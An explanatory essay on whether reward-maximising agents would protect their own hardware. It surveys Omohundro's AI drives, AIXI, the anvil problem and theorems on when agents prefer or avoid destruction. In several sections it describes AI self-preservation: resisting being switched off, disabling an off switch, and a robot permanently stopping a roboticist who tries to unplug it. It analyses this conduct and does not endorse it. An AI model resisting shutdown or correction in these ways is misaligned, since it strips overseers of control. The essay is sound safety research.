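# Would a reward-maximising agent protect its own hardware?

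## The argument that lost future reward makes an agent protect itself

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximise its total future reward. An agent that no longer exists receives no more reward. Many writers have concluded from this that a capable reward-maximiser would act to keep its own hardware intact, even if nobody had designed it to. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave a more general form of the argument, in which even a robot whose only purpose was to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off.

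The conclusion is correct for a wide class of agents. But it rests on several assumptions that writers seldom state separately, and some of them can fail even in an agent that does maximise reward.

### Agents, reward and value

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a *reward*, which is a single number. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat the agent as only its policy, a rule that takes in a history and gives the next action.

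Besides its rule, a physical agent has *hardware*, meaning its body, power supply, sensors, actuators, memory and processor. The *reward pathway* is the physical route by which reward reaches the agent. It consists of whatever generates the signal, the wiring that carries it, and the register where the agent reads it.

*Value* is the expected sum of future reward. "Expected" means that the agent averages over the futures its model predicts, in proportion to their probability. Most definitions also discount, so that later reward counts for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on from the present step onward,

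$$V = \mathbb{E}\,(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots)$$

At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the future has no end, and it determines how much distant rewards count in a present choice.

Martin and colleagues formally model an agent's destruction as death, which occurs when the environment returns no percept at a given step. The agent then takes no further actions, because its policy needs the latest percept as input. A pause after which percepts resume does not count as death. An agent's model can represent the risk of death by giving the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.97, the predicted probability of death is 0.03. This shortfall is called the *semimeasure loss*, because a semimeasure is a probability distribution whose total can be less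 than 1.

### AIXI and its boundary

The purest example of a reward-maximiser is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. It is a piece of mathematics and not a program anyone could run, because no computer can carry out the calculation it calls for. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action at step k as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

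The formula is easiest to follow from the right. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, q outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum includes every program whose output matches a given sequence, which excludes any program that gets the agent's past percepts wrong. AIXI weighs the remaining environments by simplicity. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

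The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to a final step m, the horizon. This version of AIXI ignores rewards after m, while other versions discount future rewards. To the left of the bracket, sums alternate with maximisations. The sums weigh the possible next percepts, and the maximisations pick the best action in reply to each. AIXI works through this tree of possibilities to the horizon, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the calculation when the next percept arrives.

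The formula gives the actions to each program q as inputs, so no q computes them. AIXI chooses its actions in the maximisations, which are outside every hypothesis about the world, so nothing that happens inside a hypothesis can change how AIXI will choose. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) accordingly describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", an agent whose policy no event in the environment can overwrite.

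Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the position with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay in dialogue form, describes the boundary between agent and environment as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. A robot in a laboratory is different because its processor is one of the objects in the room that it can physically affect.

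A Cartesian agent can still have a detailed model of its own hardware. Some of AIXI's programs describe a laboratory, a camera, a mechanical arm and a metal case full of circuits, but none can describe the fact that those circuits choose AIXI's actions. Critics have inferred from this that a Cartesian agent would smash its own processor because it cannot conceive that this would change its thinking. This claim is called the *anvil problem*.

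### The four premises

With these definitions the future-reward argument goes as follows.

1. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest expected future reward, according to its model.
2. Destruction of the agent's hardware ends its reward.
3. The agent's model predicts that destruction of its hardware ends its reward.
4. A stream of reward that ends is worth less to the agent than one that continues.

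Therefore, when one available action leads to the agent's destruction and another leaves its reward running, the agent will not take the destructive one.

Premise 1 stipulates the kind of agent under discussion. Premise 2 is a claim about the world that an engineer could check without knowing anything about the agent's model. Premise 3 is about the agent's beliefs, meaning only what its model predicts. The *hardware link* is the part of the model that makes this prediction true or false. Premise 4 is about where zero lies on the reward scale and whether future rewards are above or below it.

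The conclusion follows from the other three premises without premise 2, because an agent acts on its model, whether or not destruction really would end its reward. An agent whose model wrongly predicted that its reward would stop when a certain lamp went out would guard the lamp. An agent whose reward really does depend on its power supply has no reason of this kind to guard that supply if its model leaves out the dependence. Premise 2 does give a reason to expect the agent to believe that destruction would end its reward, since an agent that learns well should come to predict what is true. But how far it can learn this particular truth is less clear than it seems, because an agent can't learn from its own destruction.

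Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, notes that losing one copy of a system matters less if many others are running. He adds that such systems would usually still want to preserve themselves, because they would be surer of their own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Premise 1 is easy to assume without noticing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on alternatives to goal-directed AI, argues that training maximises the sum of expected reward from now to the end of time, so the optimal policy includes making sure that humans do not turn off the computer. This inference about the optimal policy is sound, given the other premises. It applies to an actual trained system only if that system chooses its actions by expected reward, and training by reward does not by itself guarantee that.

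Martin and colleagues prove the argument for one agent, AIμ, a variant of AIXI that knows the true environment, μ, from the start. They assume that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that at least one available action has a non-zero value. An action that leads to certain and immediate death has value 0, because an action's value is a sum over the percepts that might follow it, and none can follow death. The action with non-zero value must have positive value, because no reward is negative, so AIμ does not take the fatal action.

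The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the assumption about the sign of the rewards. It also covers a favourable case. AIμ's model is the true environment, so the premise about the world and the premise about belief are either both true or both false. The theorem applies only to death that is certain and immediate.

A companion result shows that the agent needs no concept of death to behave this way. Martin and colleagues compare an environment in which the percepts stop with one in which they continue forever but always carry a reward of 0. Every policy has the same value in both, so the agent acts as though its end had a value of zero.

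### A forgone 100, not a penalty of 100

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and discounts at 0.99. The value of surviving is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

If something destroys the agent before the next reward arrives, the agent receives no more reward, and the value is 0. The agent's only reason to survive is that it prefers 100 to 0. Martin and colleagues divide value by the total of the discount weights, which would turn the 100 into 1 but leave the 0 unchanged, so the agent would still prefer to survive.

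Informal accounts often describe such an agent as giving its own destruction a large negative utility. Tim Tyler, in an essay on machines that would not object to being switched off, calls the loss of all future utility "an extremely negative outcome". Omohundro (2009) is more careful in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference talk on the 2008 paper, where he describes actions that lead to the robot's shutdown as having "very, very low utility". "Low" is correct here, since destruction in the example above leaves the agent with 0, which is a poor result only because 100 was available.

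The two descriptions predict different behaviour. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that destroys it with probability p and otherwise raises its reward to 1.5 per step, for a value of 150. If destruction is worth 0, the gamble beats the safe 100 whenever 150(1 − p) > 100, which holds for any risk below one in three. If destruction carried a real penalty of 100, the condition would be 150(1 − p) − 100p > 100, and the agent would refuse any risk above one in five. At a risk of one in four, the agent would therefore take the gamble if destruction only meant forgoing reward, but decline it if destruction also carried the penalty.

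Unlike a fixed penalty, the loss from destruction also shrinks when the agent expects less discounted future reward. If the reward is 0.01 per step, the agent has 1 to lose. If the reward is 1 but the discount factor is 0.5, it has 2 to lose. An agent that expects a reward of 0 at every future step loses nothing if it is destroyed, so it has no reason to avoid destruction. By the same arithmetic, the agent in the original example will give up any amount of reward below 100 to avert certain destruction, but no more than 1 to remove a one per cent risk of it.

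The same argument applies to damage that doesn't destroy the agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines its agents as maximising an expected discounted sum, and it groups damage with destruction and shutdown because a damaged agent is less able to maximise that sum. In the example, the agent would lose 50 if a fault halved its reward.

A designer might add a real penalty when the agent's model leaves out the reward it would lose by being destroyed. *The Problem with AIXI* considers, in a dialogue, an agent that does not expect its reward to stop when it falls off a cliff, and asks whether a trainer could make up for this by punishing it near the edge. One speaker estimates that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as the greatest total reward the agent could still collect up to its horizon, and warns that fear of it might then dominate everything the agent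 did.

Designers can also change the value assigned to the agent's end. Tyler observes that they could in principle keep the utility of being off equal to the expected utility of being on, so that the machine would have little reason to resist either. In the formalism of Martin and colleagues, the end has a value of 0 unless someone adds an explicit state for it. Even shifting all the other rewards by the same amount can reverse the agent's preference between continuing and ending in this formalism.

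### Three claims that often run together

The argument supports the claim that an agent avoids destruction. It does not follow that the agent values survival for its own sake or that it protects every part of itself, though these stronger claims are often made alongside the first.

A reward-maximising agent values survival only as a means to reward. If it had to choose between being destroyed and running forever with a reward of 0 at each step, it would be indifferent, because both options are worth 0 to it. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would choose to keep running. If the reward-maximiser were given a reward of 1 at the moment of destruction, it would choose destruction.

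*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explicitly distinguishes self-preservation as a means from self-preservation as an end. According to the paper, the usual worry about systems that evade shutdown is that self-preservation serves many goals, so an agent may pursue it without having it as a goal in itself. The paper also describes a less familiar mechanism, which it counts as treating self-preservation as an end. Suppose a human wants the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are then useful, and so have value. If the agent mistakes value for reward, it gets a kind of proxy reward for each step, and it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking such steps.

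This case shows that an agent can try to keep running for a reason separate from the future-reward argument, but only if it makes an additional error, confusing value with reward. Even then, one could say that the agent stays on to get the proxy reward rather than as an end in itself.

The claim about parts fails for a related reason. A component matters to the agent only through its predicted effect on reward. If the agent in the example had a spare arm that never contributed to its reward, the agent's value would be 100 with or without the arm. If shedding the arm saved enough power to raise the reward to 1.01 per step, the agent's value without it would be 101, so the agent would shed it. The agent has reason to protect whatever its model predicts later reward will depend on, which may exclude much of its body and include things outside its body, such as a power station.

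### Omohundro's general argument

Omohundro's own argument does not depend on reward. It starts with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and with a result from economics. If a system's choices do not maximise the expected value of any utility function, it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example in the 2008 talk is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore spends time and energy going round in a circle. He expects that a system able to examine and rewrite itself will remove such weaknesses, and so come ever closer to maximising expected utility.

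A chess robot that is switched off plays no chess. Futures in which it is off therefore score low, as do actions that lead to them, so the robot works to avoid being switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states this argument as a single conditional about chess. The 2013 restatement adds that if the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, because a utility function about chess gives no weight to the harm.

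Some of Omohundro's audiences objected that his argument projects human feelings onto machines, or that it could apply only to creatures that had evolved. The argument withstands these objections well because none of its steps involves fear or ancestry. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) likewise attributes the incentive for self-preservation to maximising expected utility rather than to a built-in instinct. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also argues that survival matters because a destroyed system makes no further progress towards its goal, not because life is desirable in itself. The argument is more vulnerable to doubts about whether real systems will approximate expected-utility maximisers. That assumption is a forecast about what self-improvement will produce, and the simplicity of the chess example doesn't support it.

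Omohundro allows for exceptions to this tendency. On the web page for the 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also allows for perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, to which the argument does not apply. *The Off-Switch Game* analyses one way to counteract the tendency, in a setting where a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. A robot that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except where the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure how good the outcome would be, and that treats the human's decision as evidence about this, can have reason to leave the switch alone. A pure reward-maximiser may be unsure how much reward it will receive, but it has no doubt that reward is all that counts.

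*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes the premise about belief explicit. Its example is a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that this system has a strong incentive to preserve itself, *assuming* it predicts that its own destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. Their formal model is mainly about a related drive, acquiring resources. It shows that an agent will tend to seize resources because having more never narrows its options. The model applies to survival only to the extent that the agent's hardware counts as one of its resources.

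The future-reward argument applies the same reasoning to "reward received" instead of "paperclips made" or "games won". This ties the agent more closely to its own survival. A reward-maximiser cannot count reward that another machine receives, whereas a paperclip maximiser could accept being destroyed and replaced by a better factory, since paperclips count whoever makes them. Omohundro draws the same distinction between a robot that aims to win games and one that aims to increase the value in the register where it records its wins. If the second robot can reach the register, it doesn't need to play chess, but it still needs the register and something to read it.

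In another respect, the reward version is weaker than the chess version. A robot cannot win fewer than zero games of chess, so by that measure no future is worse than one without chess. But rewards can be negative, and when the rewards ahead are negative, getting 0 from then on is better than continuing.

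## When a reward-maximiser prefers being destroyed

Suppose the agent's model correctly predicts whether destruction would end its reward. The future-reward argument then depends on its last premise, that a stream of reward that ends is worth less to the agent than one that continues. This is true only if the remaining rewards add up to more than zero. If they add up to less than zero, the agent will choose destruction by the same calculation that leads other reward-maximisers to avoid it.

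### Why the end counts as zero

In Martin and colleagues' formalism, destruction has a value of zero without anyone having to specify it. The agent's predictions of the next percept leave out the probability of death, so death adds nothing to the expected sum of reward.

One could also model death as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same percept at every step, whatever it does. The designer then has to choose the reward in that percept, and the choice affects how the agent behaves while it is alive.

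Martin and colleagues connect the two models by converting an environment μ, in which some probability is missing, into an environment μ′, in which none is. Every ordinary percept keeps the probability it had in μ. The missing probability goes to a new "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and recurs forever once it appears. They prove in Theorem 5 that any policy has the same value in μ as in μ′. To do this, they split the sum for μ′ according to whether the latest percept is the death percept. The terms without it are the same as the terms for μ, and the terms with it are zero because its reward is 0.

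The theorem covers every pattern of risk, because any sequence of death probabilities has a semimeasure that matches it. But it requires the death reward to be 0. If the death percept carried a reward of −2 instead, μ and μ′ would give different values, and the agent might act differently in them.

### When every reward is negative

As described above, AIμ avoids certain and immediate death when rewards are never negative (Martin and colleagues, Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action if one is available (Theorem 8).

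The fatal action still has a value of 0. Any other action leaves some chance of at least one more percept, which carries a negative reward that no later reward can make up for. Every other action therefore has a value below 0, so the fatal action is the best one available.

Theorem 8 makes the same assumptions as Theorem 7, except that rewards must be strictly negative. If a reward of 0 were possible, an agent that could expect 0 at every future step would have no reason to prefer death to continuing. Martin and colleagues sometimes describe the theorem as a result about rewards between −1 and 0, which is correct only if 0 is excluded.

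Many agents face rewards of both signs, which neither theorem covers. AIμ still takes a certainly fatal action if its best alternative is worth less than 0. Suppose an agent will receive −1 at each of the next ten steps and +1 at every step after that. At a discount factor of 0.99, the negative rewards are worth about −9.6 and the positive ones about 90.4, so continuing is worth about 81 and the agent endures the ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the negative rewards are worth about −6.5 and the positive ones about 3.5, so continuing is worth about −3 and the agent would rather be destroyed now. Both agents have the same correct model and the same rewards, and differ only in how much they discount.

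The theorems also don't cover actions that are merely dangerous, but those cases follow from the definition of value. Suppose an agent receives −1 at every step, discounts at 0.99 and cannot destroy itself immediately. In a safe place, its future has a value of −100. In a place where it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed before each later step, the value is about −50, because it expects to collect fewer negative rewards. The agent will therefore move to the dangerous place, even if getting there adds a penalty of anything less than about 50.

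### Subtracting 2 from every reward

Consider again the agent that receives 1 at every step and discounts at 0.99, so that surviving is worth 100 and being destroyed is worth 0. Now subtract 2 from every reward. The agent receives −1 at every step, and surviving is worth

$$-1 - 0.99 - 0.99^2 - \dots = \frac{-1}{1 - 0.99} = -100$$

Destruction is still worth 0, because a stream with no percepts has no rewards to subtract 2 from. Survival is now worth −100 instead of 100, so the agent prefers destruction and will destroy itself if it can.

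If the model represents death as a permanent state, the designer can subtract 2 from the reward in that state as well, changing it from 0 to −2 per step. Entering the state is then worth −200 and continuing to live is worth −100, so the agent prefers to live. The difference between the two options is 100, the same as with the original rewards.

Adding a constant c to each reward in a stream that lasts T steps changes its value by

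$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

If every stream lasts forever, this amount is the same for all of them, so their order cannot change. If some streams end early, the amount depends on how long each one lasts. A positive constant raises the total with each further step of survival, and a negative constant lowers it. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the order unchanged. Doubling them in the original example makes surviving worth 200 and leaves destruction at 0.

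A designer could easily make this change without meaning to. One might score an agent from 0 for failure to 1 for success, while another records the same performance as points lost, from −1 for failure to 0 for success. The agent can do no worse than death on the first scale and no better on the second. Martin and colleagues describe the choice of range as, in a sense, a setting for the strength of the agent's drive to preserve itself, and tentatively suggest using it as a safety mechanism.

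Ordinary reinforcement-learning problems often include states in which the task is over, and these problems show the same sensitivity without any semimeasures. The paper presents the sensitivity as peculiar to agents that use semimeasures, because shifting the reward leaves the order of policies unchanged in the standard reinforcement-learning set-up. That is true when the reward stream never ends.

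### A grid with two exits

A well-known example is in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every non-exit square gives the same reward, and the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards.

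The stream of rewards ends when the agent reaches either exit. In *MDP*, Hahsler's programmed version of the same grid, the agent stays on an exit square once it arrives and receives a reward of 0 from then on. Each exit is a death state in the sense of Theorem 5, except that the agent also collects +1 or −1 on entering.

The best policy depends on the reward for each step spent on the grid:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
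|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for the +1 exit and take no risk of slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route to the +1 exit, with a small risk of slipping |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk |
| Below about −1.6 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. In the second row, the agent repeatedly moves into a wall because it can then slip only away from the bad exit. In the bottom row, the same agent deliberately walks into the bad exit. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the policy for each square, and in this range the agent heads for the −1 exit even from the start square.

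The +1 exit is five moves from the start and the −1 exit is four. If the agent never slips and each step carries a penalty of c, going to the good exit gives a total reward of 1 − 5c and going to the bad one gives −1 − 4c. At a penalty of 0.04, the totals are 0.80 and −1.16. At a penalty of 3, they are −14 and −13, so the agent gives up 2 points of final reward to save one step. The totals are equal at a penalty of 2. In the actual grid the threshold is lower, at about 1.6, because with slips it takes more than one step on average to get one square closer.

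The −1 exit is a stronger case than Theorem 8, in which death is worth 0, because the agent chooses this exit despite its penalty when continuing is bad enough. Even with a mild penalty of 0.04 per move, endless survival is a poor result. Hahsler ran a policy with randomly chosen actions 1,000 times, and in every run the agent wandered until the program stopped it after 100 moves, for a total of −4. It would have done better to walk directly into the −1 exit.

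The two versions of the grid also show which changes to the rewards affect the agent's choices. In *Making Complex Decisions* the agent loses 0.04 for every ordinary square it occupies, including the last one before the exit. Hahsler attaches rewards to moves instead, so the final move earns +1 or −1 without the 0.04 deduction. This raises the value of every ordinary square by 0.04 but changes none of the best actions, because every route to an exit has exactly one final move. Raising the reward for every step by 0.04 would have removed the penalty for each step, leaving the agent no reason to hurry.

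### The price of survival

Negative rewards are not the only thing that can make an agent choose destruction. Suppose that all its ordinary rewards are positive, but that someone offers it a single final payment at the moment of its destruction. Let the agent receive 1 at every step if it continues, and a payment F in place of its next reward if it accepts. It accepts when

$$F > \frac{1}{1 - \gamma}$$

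At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent prefers being destroyed if the reward for it is above 10. At 0.99, the reward has to be above 100. A more patient agent needs a larger reward because it gives more weight to the future rewards it would lose, but the threshold is finite for every discount factor below 1.

*Making Complex Decisions* shows that if no reward can exceed Rmax, no future is worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. So if ordinary rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, a final reward above 100 for being destroyed is worth more than any future the agent could have. That final reward exceeds the cap on ordinary rewards. If the designer caps every reward at 1, including the final one, an agent whose future is worth more than 1 will prefer to survive. But an agent that expects only 0.005 per step would still accept destruction for a final reward of 1, because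 its future is worth just 0.5.

The +1 exit in the grid works the same way. Without discounting, any positive reward per step eventually adds up to more than 1, so the agent never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.005 per step, an agent next to the exit would take it.

Even if the offer stays open, the agent has no reason to collect some ordinary reward first and accept later. With F = 150 and a discount factor of 0.99, accepting now is worth 150, while accepting one step later is worth 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5. Waiting is better only when F is below 100, and then never accepting is better still.

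If the reward for an action grows the longer an agent waits, there may be no best time to act. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent without discounting that can take an action once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it acts. It would get 0 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.9 at the tenth, with no reward at other times. Acting one step later is always better, but never acting is worth 0, so no policy is best. The same would be true if the action destroyed the agent, so maximising expected reward would not determine when it should act.

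An agent in danger would accept destruction for a smaller reward. Gao points out that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10 per cent chance of not reaching the next state, so an agent that does not discount but faces this risk before each later step would also require a reward of 10. If the agent discounts by a factor γ and has a chance p of being destroyed before each later step, it would require 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 1 per cent, this is about 50, half of what it would require if it were safe.

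### When the agent stops counting at a fixed step

Some agents, including the version of AIXI in the formula above, ignore every reward after a fixed horizon. If such an agent receives 1 per step and has n steps left before its horizon, it will accept destruction only in return for a final reward of at least n. It would refuse a final reward of 5 with ten steps left, but accept it with four. Once it has collected the last reward that counts, it would accept destruction without any final reward.

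So the agent's willingness to be destroyed can change even if its model and circumstances stay the same. Textbooks describe the general effect, which is that the best action can depend on how many steps are left. In *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent in the bottom row of the grid, three moves from the +1 exit, has to take the risky direct route if it has only three steps left, but can go the long way round if it has a hundred. *Exact Solution Methods* (2022), a chapter of another textbook, compares this to basketball, where a shot from half-court makes sense only in the last seconds of a game.

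A horizon also makes the agent ignore damage that would reduce its reward only after the horizon. For example, the agent will wear out its power supply to raise its present reward from 1 to 1.5 if the power supply will fail only after the horizon. A short horizon can also make the agent ignore good rewards that come later. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent that faced ten steps at −1 followed by an endless run at +1 would count only the −10 and choose destruction.

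These effects depend on the horizon being a fixed point in time. If the agent instead always looks ten steps ahead, its horizon moves forward with it, and the reward needed for it to accept destruction stays at 10.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this assumes that the missing probability in a semimeasure is the probability of death. For AIμ this is true by stipulation, because its model is the true environment and the percepts really do stop. It is less clear for AIXI, whose model is a mixture of many hypotheses, some of them generated by programs that stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI cannot exclude them. Such a program may describe a world in which the agent has died, or it may just be a predictor that has stopped working.

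Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the silent programs tend to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose that one can equally well treat the missing probability as ignorance. If the predictions for the next percept sum to 0.97, the agent has no opinion about where the other 0.03 belongs. It therefore has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the 0.03 over the possible continuations.

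The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions given a set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that values each policy under the least favourable distribution in the set, and they calculate this value with the Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the least favourable continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which by Theorem 5 has the same value as death. The worst-case value of every policy then equals its ordinary value, so an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance acts exactly like one that treats it as death.

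The two readings give different results when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment they call perilous, in which the agent has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of one half that no percept arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how the agent treats the missing half of the probability.

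If the missing half is death, the agent receives the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, which is less than 1, so the agent prefers the safe action. If the missing half is ignorance, the worst that could follow is the lowest possible reward, which is 1, at every later step. This adds 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, so the policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers action 2.

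An older method called normalisation ignores the silent programs and scales up the remaining predictions until they sum to 1, so the missing half has no effect. The agent then expects a reward of 2 at every step, and always taking action 2 is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a well-justified form of normalisation might be better than their own rule, because an ignorant agent need not assume the worst.

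The worst-case rule also prevents a shift in the rewards from making the agent prefer death. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, subtracting 2 from each makes them −2 and −1. Under the death reading, the missing probability keeps its value of 0, which is now better than anything the agent can get by living. Under the worst-case rule, it takes the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever, which is now −2 per step, or −200 in total at a discount factor of 0.99. Living at −1 per step is worth −100, so an agent with that option would stay alive. The designer obtained the same result earlier by shifting the death state by hand, but here it follows from the rule itself. An agent of this kind never prefers an action after which its model predicts nothing, whatever the reward range.

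This makes the agent worse off if the missing probability really is a chance of death. It accepts −100 to avoid −200, when it would actually have received 0. The self-destroying agent of Theorem 8 therefore receives more reward.

Wyeth and Hutter also find that the worst-case rule has a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions on the agent's utility function and model, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, getting ever closer to it. Under the death reading, this isn't possible in general once rewards can be negative. They call their analysis exploratory, and the fact that a value is easier to calculate is no evidence about what the silent programs mean. Martin and colleagues, who keep the death reading, prove that AIXI's predicted probability of death tends towards zero as long as the agent survives, even in a dangerous environment.

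## The objection that the agent's model may not link reward to its hardware

The theorems about AIμ concern an agent whose model is the true environment. Most agents have to learn their models, and a learned model can leave out the link between hardware and reward. In that case, the reward the agent would lose if its hardware were damaged does not affect its choice.

Suppose two agents run on identical robots, but only the first agent's model links reward to its hardware. Each receives a reward of 1 per step and discounts at 0.99, so surviving is worth 100. Each can drop an anvil on its own robot, which would earn it one extra point just before the anvil lands and then end its reward. The first agent values dropping the anvil at 1, so it leaves the anvil alone. The second expects its usual reward to continue after the anvil lands, so it values dropping the anvil at 101 and drops it. Both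 agents correctly maximise expected reward under their own models.

The main objection to the future-reward argument is that a very capable agent could lack the link. The usual example is AIXI.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. In his view, AIXI would expect to lose nothing by doing so, because it cannot conceive that an outside event could change the computation that produces its choices. It would then have a reason to test those of its enormous number of hypotheses that predict a reward for dropping the anvil. He made the same claim about AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a large enough computer could run because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time.

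Rob Bensinger developed the claim in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between a critic who speaks for him and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. He starts from AIXI's Cartesian boundary and adds that, among the programs that fit the agent's past, the simpler ones predict that experience will continue after the anvil lands.

Bensinger admits that it is hard to say what AIXI would expect instead. If all its percepts had come from a laboratory, it would probably expect to go on perceiving the laboratory. If it had noticed that grit on the camera lens blurs the picture, it might expect to see better without the camera. It might even expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body. Bensinger offers these as guesses and does not derive them from AIXI's definition.

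### Three links between hardware and reward

The hardware link consists of at least three separate predictions. The *body link* is the prediction that damage to the agent's limbs, sensors or power supply will lower its reward. The *pathway link* is the prediction that damage to the reward pathway will change or end the reward. The *processor link* is the prediction that damage to the processor or memory will affect the agent's reward by changing how it chooses actions.

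A Cartesian agent can easily represent the link between its body and its reward. One of AIXI's programs might simulate a laboratory in which a mechanical arm earns a reward for each box it lifts. The program takes AIXI's action as input and moves the simulated arm. If the arm has broken off, no box moves and no reward follows. AIXI could learn this regularity, like any other, from a few motor failures.

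The model can represent the pathway link too. One way for a program to produce the rewards is to simulate the physical register and copy out its contents. Suppose the register is a row of capacitors, which store numbers as electric charge. If an anvil flattens them, the prediction depends on how the program reads the register. A program that outputs the electric field at certain points in space will still output a number, perhaps 0, while one that needs intact capacitors may output nothing. The agent values these two predictions equally, because a reward of 0 forever is worth as much as no further percepts.

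A program could also get this wrong. If a power cable ended up where the capacitors had been, a program that reads the field at those points might predict a very high reward. AIXI can therefore represent the link between reward and its hardware, but it isn't guaranteed to find the correct version.

The processor link is harder to model because the maximisations that choose AIXI's actions are outside every program it uses to model its environment. If a plan includes removing a memory board at step 5, AIXI evaluates the plan by assuming that from step 6 onward it will still choose the best action in reply to each percept. A program can predict that removing the board will make the arm fail or the reward stop, but not that it will make the maximisations worse.

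Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at each step for pulling the correct lever of two, and needs a memory board to work out which is correct. Removing the board would save power and raise the reward for a correct pull to 1.01. An agent that plans as AIXI does, with a model in which the board only consumes power, predicts a value of 101 without the board and 100 with it, so it removes the board. The robot then pulls levers at random and is right half the time, so the actual value is about 50.5. This is half the predicted value because the agent assumed it would still choose correctly, which its processor could no longer do without the board.

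Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. Emmy's actions are just more facts about her environment. A robot that runs an approximation of AIXI is also part of its environment, but it plans as though it were outside it, like Alexei.

Xia proposes to solve the problem with more data, from a scanner that reports the state of each of the agent's transistors as a 0 or a 1. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings accurately. But those readings are percepts like any others, and AIXI would still calculate its future actions assuming it would have its whole history to work with.

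Some of AIXI's defenders agree about which part of its hardware the agent's model might miss. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Cole Wyeth says that Hutter, as he understands him, expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person sees their own hand holding a pen. Wyeth adds that this model will cover the agent's hardware "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits". By Wyeth's account, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice.

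### Programs that simulate the processor

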